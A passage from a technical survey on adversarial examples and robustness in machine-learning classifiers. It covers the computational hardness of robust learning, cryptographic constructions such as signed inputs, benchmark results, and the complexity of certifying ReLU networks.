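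The problem can also arise with uniformly random strings. Suppose the label is 1 only if 40 particular positions all contain a 1. Fewer than one string in 10¹² has this label, so a million examples will almost certainly all have label 0 and give no information about the positions. Yet at least half of all strings have 20 or more ones in those positions, and an attacker with 20 flips can turn any of these into a string with label 1. A classifier trained on the million examples can't detect when this has happened. Such rules are called monotone conjunctions. Gourdeau and colleagues prove that robust learning of them is feasible when the attacker can flip on the order of log n bits of an n-bit string, but needs more than polynomially many examples when the attacker can flip more.

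A learner that can ask for the labels of chosen strings avoids the problem. It starts with all ones, sets one bit at a time to 0, and sees which changes alter the label. Researchers could do something similar with photographs by asking people to label altered images, so this obstacle probably doesn't explain why image models are fragile.

A shortage of training images matters more than computational hardness. Schmidt and co-authors showed that robust learning can need many more examples than ordinary learning, and results on the RobustBench leaderboard are consistent with this. One training method scores 57.09% without additional images and 67.73% with 20 million synthetic ones, even though the second network is slightly smaller. RobustBench does not count these synthetic images as outside data, because the generator learned from the original training set. The original images therefore already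 contained the useful information, but earlier methods failed to extract it.

### Why training could fail on an easy task

Even if robust classifiers exist and the data is sufficient, a failure of today's training methods shows little about what other efficient methods could do. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about why adversarial examples exist, and proposes that they exist because the set of inputs a network assigns to a concept has far too many dimensions.

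An older explanation is concentration of measure, the high-dimensional effect behind the argument by Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi. Gourdeau and colleagues cite a result by Diochnos and co-authors for uniformly random strings of n bits. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of strings, an attacker who can flip on the order of √n bits can cause errors on half of them. For n = 10,000, about 116 flips are enough, however the errors are arranged. The number of ones in such a string has a standard deviation of 50, and the 1% of strings with the most ones begins 2.33 standard deviations above the average, or about 116 ones.

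Concentration therefore makes a small ordinary error rate very harmful to robustness, but it doesn't affect a classifier that makes no errors. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) found evidence that dimension affects robustness in controlled families of image datasets. But people look at the same images, so dimension alone can't explain why networks do worse than people.

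Ilyas and co-authors proposed in 2019 that images contain patterns that predict the label well but can be erased or replaced by a small change. A network trained only for accuracy tends to learn these patterns because they improve its predictions. In their best-known experiment, they altered images slightly so that a network misclassified them, relabelled each image with the class the network had assigned, and trained a second network on the result. The labels looked wrong to people, yet the second network did well on ordinary test images, so the altered patterns must have carried real information about the classes.

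This account is compatible with hardness. The label bit in the artificial tasks is a fragile pattern, and those tasks are hard because nothing learnable remains once the attacker has erased it. Whether hardness also explains errors on photographs depends on how much learnable information remains after an attack. The account is incomplete, however, because *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) identifies adversarial examples that do not depend on fragile patterns, which it calls "adversarial bugs".

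The clearest case against inferring hardness from failure comes from Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*. They consider training inputs x₁, …, xₘ of length √d in d dimensions, with labels yᵢ of +1 or −1. No two inputs are very similar: their inner products are at most cd in size, for some constant c below 1. A robust two-layer network for these examples is easy to write down. It has one neuron per example, which computes

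$$\max\Big(0,\ \frac{2\,x_i\cdot x}{d(1-c)}-\frac{1+c}{1-c}\Big)$$

and the network adds up these values with signs yᵢ. Before the cut-off at zero, neuron i has the value 1 on its own example and at most −1 on every other. A change of length up to (1 − c)√d/4 shifts these values by at most 1/2, so the right neuron stays on and the others stay off. With d = 10,000 and c = 1/2, the network withstands any change of length 12.5 to inputs of length 100.

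Gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, finds a much worse network. If it fits the data, it approaches a network that satisfies the optimality conditions for classifying every example by a fixed margin with the smallest possible weights. In such a network, each neuron's weights combine many training inputs. The attacker can therefore use a multiple of

$$z=\sum_i y_i x_i$$

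subtracting it from inputs labelled +1 and adding it to inputs labelled −1. This moves the input only slightly along each training example, but the effects add up. With about d nearly orthogonal examples, a change of constant length flips every label, while the hand-built network withstands changes of order √d. The same change works for every two-layer network that gradient flow could reach on this data. This fits the common observation that one perturbation often fools several networks.

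The proof covers only data sets that are small relative to the dimension, or in which few examples lie exactly at the margin. In experiments, though, the same change flipped almost all labels in much larger data sets. The hand-built network memorises its examples and gives no useful answer far from them. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) studied clustered data and showed that gradient flow finds networks that classify new inputs well but are fragile, even though robust networks that fit the data exist.

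So gradient descent can miss a robust network that a simple program could construct in one pass through the data. This helps explain why ordinary networks score 0% under attack. It explains less about the models at the top of the leaderboard, because their training includes adversarial examples and so has a different objective.

### If image recognition were hard in the cryptographic sense

Degwekar and colleagues approach the question from the other side and ask what would follow if a natural task were hard in the way that the artificial ones are. Suppose an efficient procedure generates two-class tasks and their inputs, and two conditions hold:

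- Some classifier, fast or slow, is right on at least 90% of inputs of each class under every change within the radius.
- A single efficient attacker changes inputs so that every efficiently learned classifier is right on at most 60% of them.

Then one-way functions exist.

The proof compares the attacked inputs of class 0 with those of class 1. The robust classifier outputs 1 on at most 10% of the class 0 inputs and at least 90% of the class 1 inputs, so it distinguishes them with advantage at least 0.8. An efficient learner with 60% accuracy has an advantage of only 0.2. The two distributions are therefore statistically far apart but hard to distinguish efficiently, and by a standard theorem, any such pair yields a one-way function.

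Roughly, the function takes the coin tosses that choose the task, the training examples, the class, the input and the attack. It outputs the labelled training examples and the attacked input, and is easy to compute. Anyone who could work backwards from the output to suitable coin tosses would learn the class of the attacked input.

The exact percentages matter little, because the standard theorem only requires the square of the larger advantage to exceed the smaller one. The larger advantage here is 0.8, and its square, 0.64, corresponds to an accuracy of 82%. A task where efficient learners could reach 81% but no more would therefore also yield a one-way function.

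Some tasks would also provide a weak form of public-key encryption. To encrypt a bit, the sender generates a fresh input of class 0 or 1 and applies the attack, and the receiver decrypts the result with the robust classifier. This requires that anyone can learn to generate fresh inputs, and that the receiver can create a task together with its robust classifier. The noisy-codeword task meets both requirements, and the proof that it is hard is the same as the security proof of an encryption scheme by Michael Alekhnovich. The task with a secret function fails the first requirement. For photographs, image generators now come close to meeting the first requirement, but the second is not met because nobody can create a new photograph-classification task together with a secret robust classifier for it.

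Degwekar and colleagues say they would be very surprised if natural tasks such as image classification produced public-key encryption, or even one-way functions. They therefore suggest, optimistically, that if a natural task has a robust classifier, an efficient method can find it, but researchers have not yet discovered that method. Human vision gives this some support, because evolution and childhood learning produced it with limited computation, which would not have been enough to find a 128-bit key by guessing.

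The theorem leaves considerable room for the opposite reading, though. It assumes an attacker that is constructive, meaning that it finds the harmful changes, and universal, meaning that it defeats every learned classifier. The first requirement is reasonable, since adversarial examples that nobody can find do little harm. But real attacks are usually not universal, because they adapt to the model they target. Degwekar and colleagues do not know whether hardness against adaptive attackers implies cryptography. For any time limit T, they can construct one attacker that defeats all classifiers running within T, but this attacker may need more time than the classifiers, so the construction is not enough to give a one-way function.

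The theorem also requires that inputs can be generated efficiently. The earlier task built from a function that no efficient program can predict meets both of the listed conditions without a cryptographic assumption, but it gives no one-way function because nobody can generate its inputs efficiently. A natural task might be hard in a similar way. Gourdeau and colleagues also show that any class of rules that is hard to learn at all yields a task that is easy to learn but hard to learn robustly. They note that experts do not believe the existence of such classes is enough for one-way functions.

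Most cryptographers think that one-way functions exist, so the theorem's conclusion is not absurd. The optimistic reading rests on the intuition that such functions are unlikely to be found in photographs. I find this plausible, but it has not been proved.

### Simple classifiers with a proved answer

For halfspaces, the linear classifiers that answer according to the sign of w·x, robust learning is usually efficient. *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* (Montasser, Goel and colleagues, 2020) shows how to turn a fast certifier into a fast learner when some halfspace makes no robust errors. The learner picks weights w and runs the certifier on every training example. If w misclassifies a changed version of an example, the certifier returns that changed input z and its label y. Good weights must satisfy y(w·z) > 0, so the learner can discard any weights that violate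 this condition. The ellipsoid method, a standard procedure, repeats this elimination and finds good weights in a polynomial number of steps. For the usual measures of distance, efficient robust learning is still possible when the labels contain random errors.

If an adversary chooses which labels are wrong, finding the best robust halfspace is intractable in the strict formulation, as *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise* (2020) explains. But this is weak evidence that robustness causes the difficulty, because learning halfspaces without requiring robustness is also intractable with such labels.

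Quadratic classifiers, which classify an input by the sign of a degree-2 polynomial, can be learned efficiently in the ordinary setting when one of them fits the data. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023), Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan proved that learning them robustly is intractable when the attacker can change every coordinate by a limited amount. The proof assumes that efficient randomised algorithms cannot solve all NP problems. A short formula gives the attacker's best change against a linear classifier, but finding it for a quadratic one is NP-hard in general. Robust learning can therefore become hard even for quite simple models with no hidden key. However, the result concerns worst-case data sets, and learning from photographs may be much easier.

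### What the best models achieve

The highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen by about 30 percentage points since 2018, according to RobustBench. The attacker can change each pixel by up to 8/255:

| Year | Best new result | Additional training images |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% | none |
| 2019 | 59.53% | yes |
| 2020 | 65.87% | yes |
| 2021 | 66.56% | yes |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 50 million synthetic |
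| 2024 | 73.71% | 300 million synthetic |

Bunzel reports 75.28% for a later model under the standard attacks, but a more specific attack has since reduced this to 73.10%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks the model by Bartoldson and colleagues first, and the leaderboard has no CIFAR-10 entry from 2025 or 2026.

Harder datasets leave more room for improvement. The best CIFAR-100 model on RobustBench scores 42.66%. On ImageNet, the 30 models in Bunzel's comparison average 46.69% under attacks that change each pixel by at most 4/255. Robust models are also less accurate on ordinary images than normally trained networks of the same or a similar design, by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

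These results look different from those on the artificial hard tasks, where every efficient learner stays at chance level under attack. Chance on CIFAR-10 is 10%. The theorem about one-way functions concerns two classes, but a model that is right 73.71% of the time among ten classes does at least as well, on average, when choosing between the correct class and one other. That is above the 60% in the theorem's second condition.

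The improvement has also been gradual. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on different amounts of synthetic data, and found that the loss under attack closely follows

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and E is a floor that remains however large both become. The other constants are fitted to the results. Under this formula, each halving of the loss above the floor multiplies the required network and data by fixed factors. That is a polynomial cost, whereas someone searching for a secret key makes no progress until they find it.

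By their estimate, matching people would still take about 10³⁰ operations, even with unlimited perfect data, while their best model took somewhat more than 10²¹. The formula predicts a plateau near 90%, close to the human score. This extrapolation is very uncertain because it spans nearly nine orders of magnitude, and it assumes the same type of network and training method. Evidence from other scaling studies is only loosely comparable. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), for example, found that ten times more data reduced attack success by 3.2% on average and a model ten times larger reduced it by 13.4%, but it tested with random noise, masks and image corruptions instead of worst-case small changes.

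The trend suggests that fragility comes more from a shortage of useful data and inefficient training than from cryptographic hardness. Computation is still an obstacle in practice, since current methods need far too much of it. A weaker form of the hardness explanation could be true if efficient learning is possible for most images but not for some of the others, and a slowly rising average score can't rule that out.

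## Models whose adversarial examples exist but cannot be found

Limits on computation can also help the defender. A model may have an adversarial example near almost every input and still withstand attack, if nobody can find those examples in a reasonable time. Garg and colleagues call this computational robustness. They define it through a game, as cryptographers do for signatures:

1. A challenger trains a classifier h, draws a new input x with its label y, and shows both to the attacker.
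2. The attacker may query h and draw further examples, and then submits an input x′.
3. The attacker wins if x′ lies within the perturbation radius of x and h gives it a label other than y.

The classifier may also refuse to answer if it detects tampering. The attack fails if the classifier refuses a changed input. Refusing an unchanged input counts as an error, so a classifier can't score well by refusing everything.

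A model has computational risk α if every efficient attacker succeeds with probability at most α plus a negligible amount. An attacker with unlimited computing power may succeed with a higher probability, β. Ordinary robustness requires β to be small, while computational robustness only requires α to be small. If α is 1% and β is 90%, most inputs have adversarial examples and therefore can't have certificates, but efficient attackers succeed on at most about 1% of inputs.

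Computational robustness means resisting every efficient attacker, including those nobody has thought of, so testing can't establish it. Marro and Lombardi list defences that looked strong until someone adjusted the attack. Carlini and Wagner broke defensive distillation, which trains a network on the outputs of another network, and He and co-authors fooled ensembles of weak defences. Establishing computational robustness requires a proof that any successful attack would also solve a problem experts believe to be hard. NP-hardness is not enough. Marro and Lombardi prove that attacking a common type of neural network is NP-hard in the worst case, but attackers regularly succeed against the networks people actually train.

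### Signing the inputs

Garg and colleagues start with any classification task and any accurate but fragile classifier h for it. The classifier has error rate α, and a computationally unbounded attacker who can flip b bits succeeds with probability β. They then attach a digital signature to each input. Whoever generates an input x creates a fresh pair of keys, signs x with the secret key, and encodes the public key with an error-correcting code. The full input is x followed by the signature and the encoded public key, and it keeps the label of x.

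The new classifier decodes the public key and verifies the signature. If the signature is valid, it answers h(x), and otherwise it refuses. An attacker could try to change any of the three parts:

- Changing x invalidates the signature, and the attacker can't produce a new one without the secret key.
- Changing only the signature leaves x, and therefore h(x), as it was.
- Substituting a public key whose secret key the attacker knows would work, but the decoder corrects small changes, so the substitution takes more flips than the radius allows.

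An efficient attacker therefore wins only if h was already wrong about x, which has probability α, or if the attacker forges a signature, which has negligible probability. An unbounded attacker can try every possible signature until one is valid for the altered x, and so wins with probability at least β, using at most b flips plus one for each bit of the signature.

Suppose x has 1,000 bits, the signature 500 and the encoded key 20,000, and the decoder can correct 2,000 flips. An efficient attacker with 2,000 flips could overwrite all of x and the signature and still gain nothing. If 10 flips in x are enough to fool h, an unbounded attacker needs at most 510 flips. To keep signatures short relative to very long inputs, Garg and colleagues assume that some one-way functions take exponential time to invert, which is a stronger assumption than that one-way functions exist.

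The classifier h is no better than before, though. The signature only protects x from changes made after signing. If someone puts a sticker on a road sign and a camera then photographs and signs the scene, the signature is valid and h may still be wrong. The fresh keys are also a weakness in practice, because anyone can create a key pair and sign an input of their choice, and the new classifier would accept it. Only the limit on flips rules this out, and it does so because the encoded key makes up most of the input.

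Garg and colleagues use fresh keys to avoid two problems with a single fixed key held by a trusted signer. A fixed key would prevent strangers from signing, but the learner would need the public key as well as the training examples, and nobody without the secret key could generate new examples.

Refusing to answer is not always acceptable either, since an attacker can cause a refusal by flipping a single bit of x, and a car that reads road signs must act even when its classifier refuses. Garg and colleagues therefore give another task, in which the classifier always answers. Each input contains a message and a public key, both protected by an error-correcting code, and n copies of a short string. The string is a valid signature on the message if the label is 1 and a random invalid one if the label is 0. The classifier answers 1 if at least one copy is valid.

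An attacker can't turn a 1 into a 0 without damaging all n copies, which takes more flips than are allowed, and can't turn a 0 into a 1 without forging a signature. Efficient attackers therefore almost never succeed, but an unbounded attacker can forge one signature and use it to fool the classifier on every input with label 0, which is half of all inputs. But the label only records whether a signature is valid, so this method can't be added to an existing task such as image recognition.

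Computational robustness can be useful even when a truly robust classifier exists, because sometimes no efficient learner can find that classifier. Garg and colleagues construct such cases by adding signatures to the hard-to-learn tasks of Bubeck and colleagues and of Degwekar and colleagues. In the task with a secret function, for example, a signature on x prevents an efficient attacker from flipping the label bit unnoticed. The simple classifier that reads this bit is therefore computationally robust, though every efficiently learned classifier remains vulnerable to unbounded attackers.

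### A gap between attackers requires hard problems

Garg and colleagues also prove a converse. If training is efficient, inputs can be generated efficiently, and β exceeds α by at least 1/p(n) for some polynomial p, then NP contains problems that are hard on average. More precisely, an efficient procedure can generate logical formulas that almost always have a solution, but no efficient algorithm finds one with more than negligible probability.

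The proof turns the game into a procedure that trains a classifier h, draws an input x with label y, and writes a formula for the statement "some x′ within the radius of x has h(x′) ≠ y". A solution to the formula is an adversarial example. The formula has a solution with probability at least β, but efficient algorithms find one with probability at most about α.

To widen the gap, the procedure combines many such puzzles and requires solutions to a fraction (α + β)/2 of them, which is half when α = 10% and β = 90%. About 90% of the puzzles have solutions, so the combined puzzle is almost always solvable. An efficient algorithm that often solved half of them would also solve a single puzzle hidden among the others too often. Requiring solutions to many combined puzzles at once then makes an efficient algorithm's chance of success negligible.

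So nobody can prove such a gap unconditionally without also proving that P differs from NP. The converse is weaker than the one by Degwekar and colleagues, which yields one-way functions. A one-way function requires hard problems that come with their solutions, but here an adversarial example probably exists and the procedure doesn't produce it. Garg and colleagues leave open whether computational robustness is possible for natural tasks such as image classification, and whether it also implies one-way functions.

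### An efficient attack on independent coordinates

For some data, hardness can't protect the model at all. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, studied inputs whose n coordinates are independent of one another, such as uniformly random bit strings. The earlier concentration argument showed that if a classifier is wrong on a constant fraction of such inputs, most inputs have an error within about √n changes. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody proved that an efficient attacker can find these errors. If the initial error rate is μ, the attacker can raise it to ρ by changing, on average, at most

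$$\frac{2}{\mu}\sqrt{n\,\ln\frac{2}{1-\rho}}$$

coordinates. With a million coordinates and an error rate of 10%, about 46,000 changes, or 4.6% of the coordinates, are enough to cause errors on 99% of inputs.

The attacker goes through the coordinates in order and tracks the probability that the classifier will be wrong if the remaining coordinates are random. This probability starts at μ and ends at 1 if the final input causes an error, or 0 if it doesn't. The attacker can estimate it at each step by completing the input at random many times and checking how often the classifier errs. If some value of the next coordinate would raise the probability by at least a threshold τ, the attacker chooses that value. If the original value would lower it by τ or more, the attacker replaces it. Otherwise the attacker leaves the coordinate unchanged.

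The unchanged coordinates each move the probability by less than about τ, and together they typically move it by at most about τ√n. The attacker sets τ somewhat below μ/√n so that these movements rarely bring the probability down to 0. Each change the attacker makes raises the probability by about τ, and the probability can't exceed 1, so the number of changes is of order 1/τ, or √n/μ.

This bound is weak when the classifier is accurate. At an initial error rate of 1%, it allows about 460,000 changes out of a million. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) reduced the number of changes to the order of √(n ln(1/(μδ))), which is optimal up to a constant factor. Here μ is the initial error rate and δ is the share of inputs on which the attack may fail. With δ = 1%, lowering the initial error rate from 10% to 1% raises this bound by only about 15%,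 whereas it raised the earlier one tenfold. The paper also shows that attackers who only query inputs close to the original can need exponentially many queries, so a failed local search is poor evidence that errors are hard to find.

The signed task resists efficient attackers who can flip a constant fraction of all bits, which for large n is far more than √n. The two results are compatible mainly because the parts of a signed input are not independent, since the valid signatures depend on x. The attack could still find an x′ on which h is wrong, but x′ would have no valid signature.

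Etesami and colleagues extend their attack to coordinates that depend on earlier ones, but this does not break the signed task either. After the attacker changes a coordinate, the data-generating process redraws all later coordinates. For signed inputs, the honest signer would therefore sign the altered x. The extension also counts only the attacker's own changes, so the final string may differ from the original in many more places.

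The attack's other conditions matter less for this comparison, but they limit its use elsewhere. The classifier must be wrong on a non-negligible share of inputs. An error counts when the classifier's answer differs from the true label of the changed input, which the attacker must be able to query, whereas Garg and colleagues use the label of the original input. Photographs meet neither set of conditions, since nearby pixels are strongly correlated and ordinary image datasets carry no signatures, so neither result settles whether adversarial examples for image classifiers can be made hard to find.

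### When someone holds the secret

Suppose the bank accepts only applications signed by a central office, and its classifier checks every signature against one fixed public key. Anyone with the office's secret key can alter an application, sign the new version and get a wrong decision. Nobody else can do this efficiently, so whether the model is robust depends on whether the attacker has the key.

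The model is computationally robust against applicants who have no access to the key, but not against the office, an employee who copied the key, or any customer they help. The formula for robust loss counts adversarial examples regardless of who can find them, so by that measure the model is not robust at all. The bank can rely on the model only as far as it trusts everyone who has ever had the key, including Snoogle if Snoogle set up the keys. The bank cannot find out whether a copy of the key exists by examining the model. A dishonest trainer could also use signatures to plant adversarial examples instead of preventing them.

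Calling a model with a fixed key computationally robust also raises a technical problem. The definition covers every attack program of polynomial size, including one that has the secret key written into it. So an efficient attack exists, and the only protection is that outsiders don't know the program. Fresh keys avoid this problem, because a program written in advance can't contain a key that the generator hasn't drawn yet. But the theorem still assumes that the generator discards each secret key and does not help the attacker.

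### Attackers and defenders with different budgets

More recent work compares attackers and defenders with specific amounts of computing power. In *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024), Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues let the attacker submit any inputs, not just small changes to existing ones, and let the defender flag suspicious inputs. They prove that every learnable classification task has at least one of three things: a defence, a hidden watermark that proves who trained a model, or a transferable attack. A transferable attack produces inputs that look like ordinary data and fool every defender limited to a given amount of computing power.

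*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) shows that the watermark can be dropped from this list if one side has roughly the square of the other's computing power. Either some attack with a computing budget of about S fools all defenders with budgets somewhat below √S, or some defence with a budget of about S withstands all attackers with budgets somewhat below √S. The guarantees are weak, however. In one setting, the attack causes errors on at least 10% of inputs, while the defence ensures only that an attacker either causes errors on at most 25% of inputs or changes the rate of flagged inputs by at least 0.005 percentage points.

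Their example of a transferable attack reverses the roles in the bank's case, because a secret would help the defender. Each ordinary input contains a public key, a bit, and an encrypted copy of that bit. The label is the value of the encrypted bit, so a learner can get it by reading the unencrypted one. The attacker replaces the unencrypted bit with a random one, which disagrees with the encrypted bit half the time. No efficient defender can detect the change or do better than guessing, but anyone with the decryption key could answer correctly every time.

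They also prove that computation after the input arrives can provide robustness that no fixed model of limited running time can. In their task, each question is a stage in a long calculation that can't be shortened, and a valid answer must be a stage some way further on. The attacker feeds the model's answers back to it as new questions until the work stored during training runs out. Encryption prevents the model from recognising how far along a question is. A defender who continues the calculation on the encrypted data needs only about √S additional steps per question after training with budget S. This result relies on several strong cryptographic assumptions, and it doesn't apply directly to classifiers because it concerns tasks with many valid answers. Croce and co-authors tested defences for image classifiers that do extra computation on each input, and found that none improved on fixed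 models once the attacks adapted to them.

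## How hard it is to certify a given model

Suppose the bank's supplier is honest and hands over an ordinary neural network with all its weights. The bank wants to know whether any small change to one application would reverse the decision. It can compute the network's answer to a single input almost instantly, but it can't try every such change.

Most of the theory concerns ReLU networks, in which each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and a constant to get a number z, then outputs max(0, z). The neuron is active if z is positive and inactive otherwise. Let m(x′) be the network's score for the correct class on input x′, minus its highest score for any other class. Exact verification around an input x means deciding whether

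$$m(x')>0\quad\text{for every }x'\text{ with }\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon$$

An x′ for which this fails is a violation. A verifier is sound if it never certifies an input that has a violation within the radius, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time.

### Turning logic into a network

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that finding a violation is NP-hard. Their argument turns logical formulas from the 3-SAT problem into networks. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause. No efficient algorithm can do this for all formulas unless P = NP.

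Write true as 1 and false as 0, so that "not c" becomes 1 − c. A clause with the three terms q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

$$1-\max(0,\;1-q_1-q_2-q_3)$$

Each clause's value is 1 if at least one of its terms is true and 0 if none is. The network outputs the sum of these values over all n clauses. This sum equals n only if the assignment satisfies the whole formula, so anyone who can tell whether the output reaches n can solve 3-SAT. Each input ranges from 0 to 1, which is the same as letting it change by up to 1/2 from a starting value of 1/2.

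However, the inputs need not be exactly 0 or 1, and setting them all to 1/2 makes every clause of every formula equal to 1. Katz and colleagues added neurons to exclude such values, but *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) showed that this part of the proof was flawed and repaired it. One condition that works is max(0, x − 1/2) + max(0, 1/2 − x) = 1/2, which holds only at 0 and 1.

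Sälzer and Lange also proved that the problem stays NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer, one output, and only three distinct values for the weights and constants (one negative, zero and one positive). But once the set of active neurons is fixed, the network becomes linear and a linear program can solve the problem. A network with k ReLU neurons therefore requires at most 2ᵏ linear programs, which is feasible when k is small.

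Deciding whether a network is robust, meaning that no violation exists, is coNP-complete. Running the network once is enough to confirm a violation. But if NP and coNP differ, as most theorists believe, some robust networks have no short proof of robustness in any proof system.

### Approximate answers and restricted networks

The bank might be satisfied with an approximate answer. Let r₀ be the size of the smallest change that causes an error, and suppose a certifier guarantees safety up to some smaller radius r. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) measures the size of a change by summing the changes to all coordinates, and proves that unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always keep the ratio r₀/r below 0.99 ln n for networks with n neurons. The theorem describes growth with n and does not fix the ratio for a network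 of any particular size.

Restricting the number of inputs does not help much either. A network with d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n neurons in each hidden layer can have up to about n^((ℓ−1)d) linear regions, which a verifier can check one by one. With n = 100, ℓ = 3 and d = 5, that is about 10²⁰ regions. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved under standard assumptions that the exponent must grow with d for any algorithm. They also claimed that checking every region is close to optimal, but this relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT takes exponential time. OpenAI's AI refuted that hypothesis in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof.

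Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) showed in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* that verification is NP-complete even for networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and four neurons per layer, if the network can be deep. In their proof, the input's base-4 digits encode a truth assignment, with 1 for true and 3 for false, and the layers read the digits one at a time. Using only the digits 1 and 3 leaves gaps between valid inputs. Binary digits would not work because the first digit changes when the input passes 1/2, and the network's output can't jump there. A preliminary part of the network excludes inputs that are not close to a valid code. With one neuron per layer, verification takes polynomial time, and the cases of two and three neurons remain open.

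Exact verification of such networks stays hard even when small random noise disrupts the precise fit of their weights, assuming that efficient randomised algorithms cannot solve all NP problems. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) proves this for noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005, added to every weight. The proof uses formulas with m clauses for which it is already NP-hard to distinguish two cases: either some assignment satisfies all the clauses, or every assignment satisfies at most 90% of them. Before the noise is added, the network's highest output is m/3 in the first case and at most 0.3m in the second. This gap and the total effect of the noise both grow in proportion to m, but the noise is too small to close the gap.

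Other questions are harder still. According to *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026), no algorithm can approximate the worst output in all cases if a network may run repeatedly on its own output with no limit on the number of steps. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) shows that deciding whether a fault in the weights can cause a violation is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has a real solution, which theorists believe is harder than NP. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) shows that verifying one simplified type of transformer, the architecture behind language models, can require exponential memory. That result covers inputs of any length, so it doesn't apply directly to small changes to one input.

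### What worst-case hardness implies about one network

These theorems show that, unless P = NP, no certifier can be fast, sound and complete on every network. They imply little about how hard it is to certify a particular network, because the networks in the proofs encode logical formulas, and nobody has shown that training on loan data or photographs produces anything similar. Soltanalian states that the theorem does not imply that typical trained networks are hard to certify.

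Certification is easy when no neuron can switch between active and inactive within the radius. The network is then linear in that region, so the margin formula for linear classifiers gives the exact answer. The difficulty comes from neurons that can switch, and some training methods are designed to reduce their number.

The difficulty also depends on how the network is written. Relusplitter, a tool by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but more of its neurons can switch on or off. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) used it in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* to make older test problems harder. A verifier may therefore fail because of how a network is written, even if the function it computes is simple.

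All this assumes that the bank can see the weights. Certification can be much harder if the bank has only labelled examples. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (2026) studies how many examples are needed to rule out every incorrect model in a class. Suppose that for each pattern of t chosen input bits, the class contains a model that errs only on inputs with that pattern. Ruling out all of these models takes at least one example of each pattern, so at least 2ᵗ examples, which is more than a trillion for t = 40.

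### Splitting and relaxing

Katz and colleagues tested their verifier on 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLU neurons, and each neuron can be active or inactive, so there are up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations. The verifier considers a neuron's two states separately only when it has to. It proved, for example, that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close and on a collision course. Some of the original checks took days, while the 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each.

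Modern verifiers first try a convex relaxation, which replaces each neuron with a simpler set of possible outputs. If a neuron's sum z can range from l < 0 to u > 0, Weng and colleagues use the bounds

$$\frac{u}{u-l}\,z\;\le\;\max(0,z)\;\le\;\frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l)$$

These bounds are linear, so a verifier can carry them through the layers with ordinary matrix operations. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, a relaxation must include every output that the real network can produce, though it may also include outputs that the network can't. If the margin stays positive for every output in the relaxation, the input is safe. If not, the result is inconclusive. On small networks, the radii that Weng and colleagues certified were two to three times smaller than the exact values, but their method was more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex.

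A small example shows what a relaxation loses. Let x range from −1 to 1, and let the margin be

$$m(x)=\max(0,x+1)-\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)-0.8$$

The margin is always 0.2, because max(0, x) − max(0, −x) = x. But the tightest relaxation that treats each neuron separately can't certify that the margin is positive. At x = 0, it allows max(0, x) to be as high as 1/2 while max(0, −x) is 0, so its lower bound on the margin is 1 − 0.5 + 0 − 0.8 = −0.3.

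Branch and bound solves the problem by splitting the range at x = 0. In each half, every neuron is either always active or always inactive, so the relaxation is exact and gives 0.2. A large network may need many such splits, and in the worst case their number grows exponentially.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, tested whether verifiers could avoid splitting by solving the relaxed problem better. They used more than 22 years of processor time to compute the best bounds that any method in a broad family of relaxations could reach. These bounds barely narrowed the gap between the changes that existing verifiers could rule out and those with which attacks succeeded. The researchers called the limit on these methods the convex relaxation barrier.

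*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) got past the original barrier with a tighter relaxation of single neurons. Another way is to relax several neurons together. In the example, a joint relaxation could preserve the identity max(0, x) − max(0, −x) = x, and would then certify the input without splitting. But *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) proves that joint relaxations also fail on some networks, however much computation they use. They become complete only if the verifier also splits the input region or rewrites the network in an equivalent form.

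### Networks that are easy to certify by design

A trainer can also choose a network that is easy to certify. A function f has Lipschitz constant K if moving the input by a distance r never changes f by more than Kr. For a two-class model that answers according to the sign of f, this gives a certificate immediately. The sign can't change until f has moved by |f(x)|, so the answer is safe within a radius of

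$$\frac{|f(x)|}{K}$$

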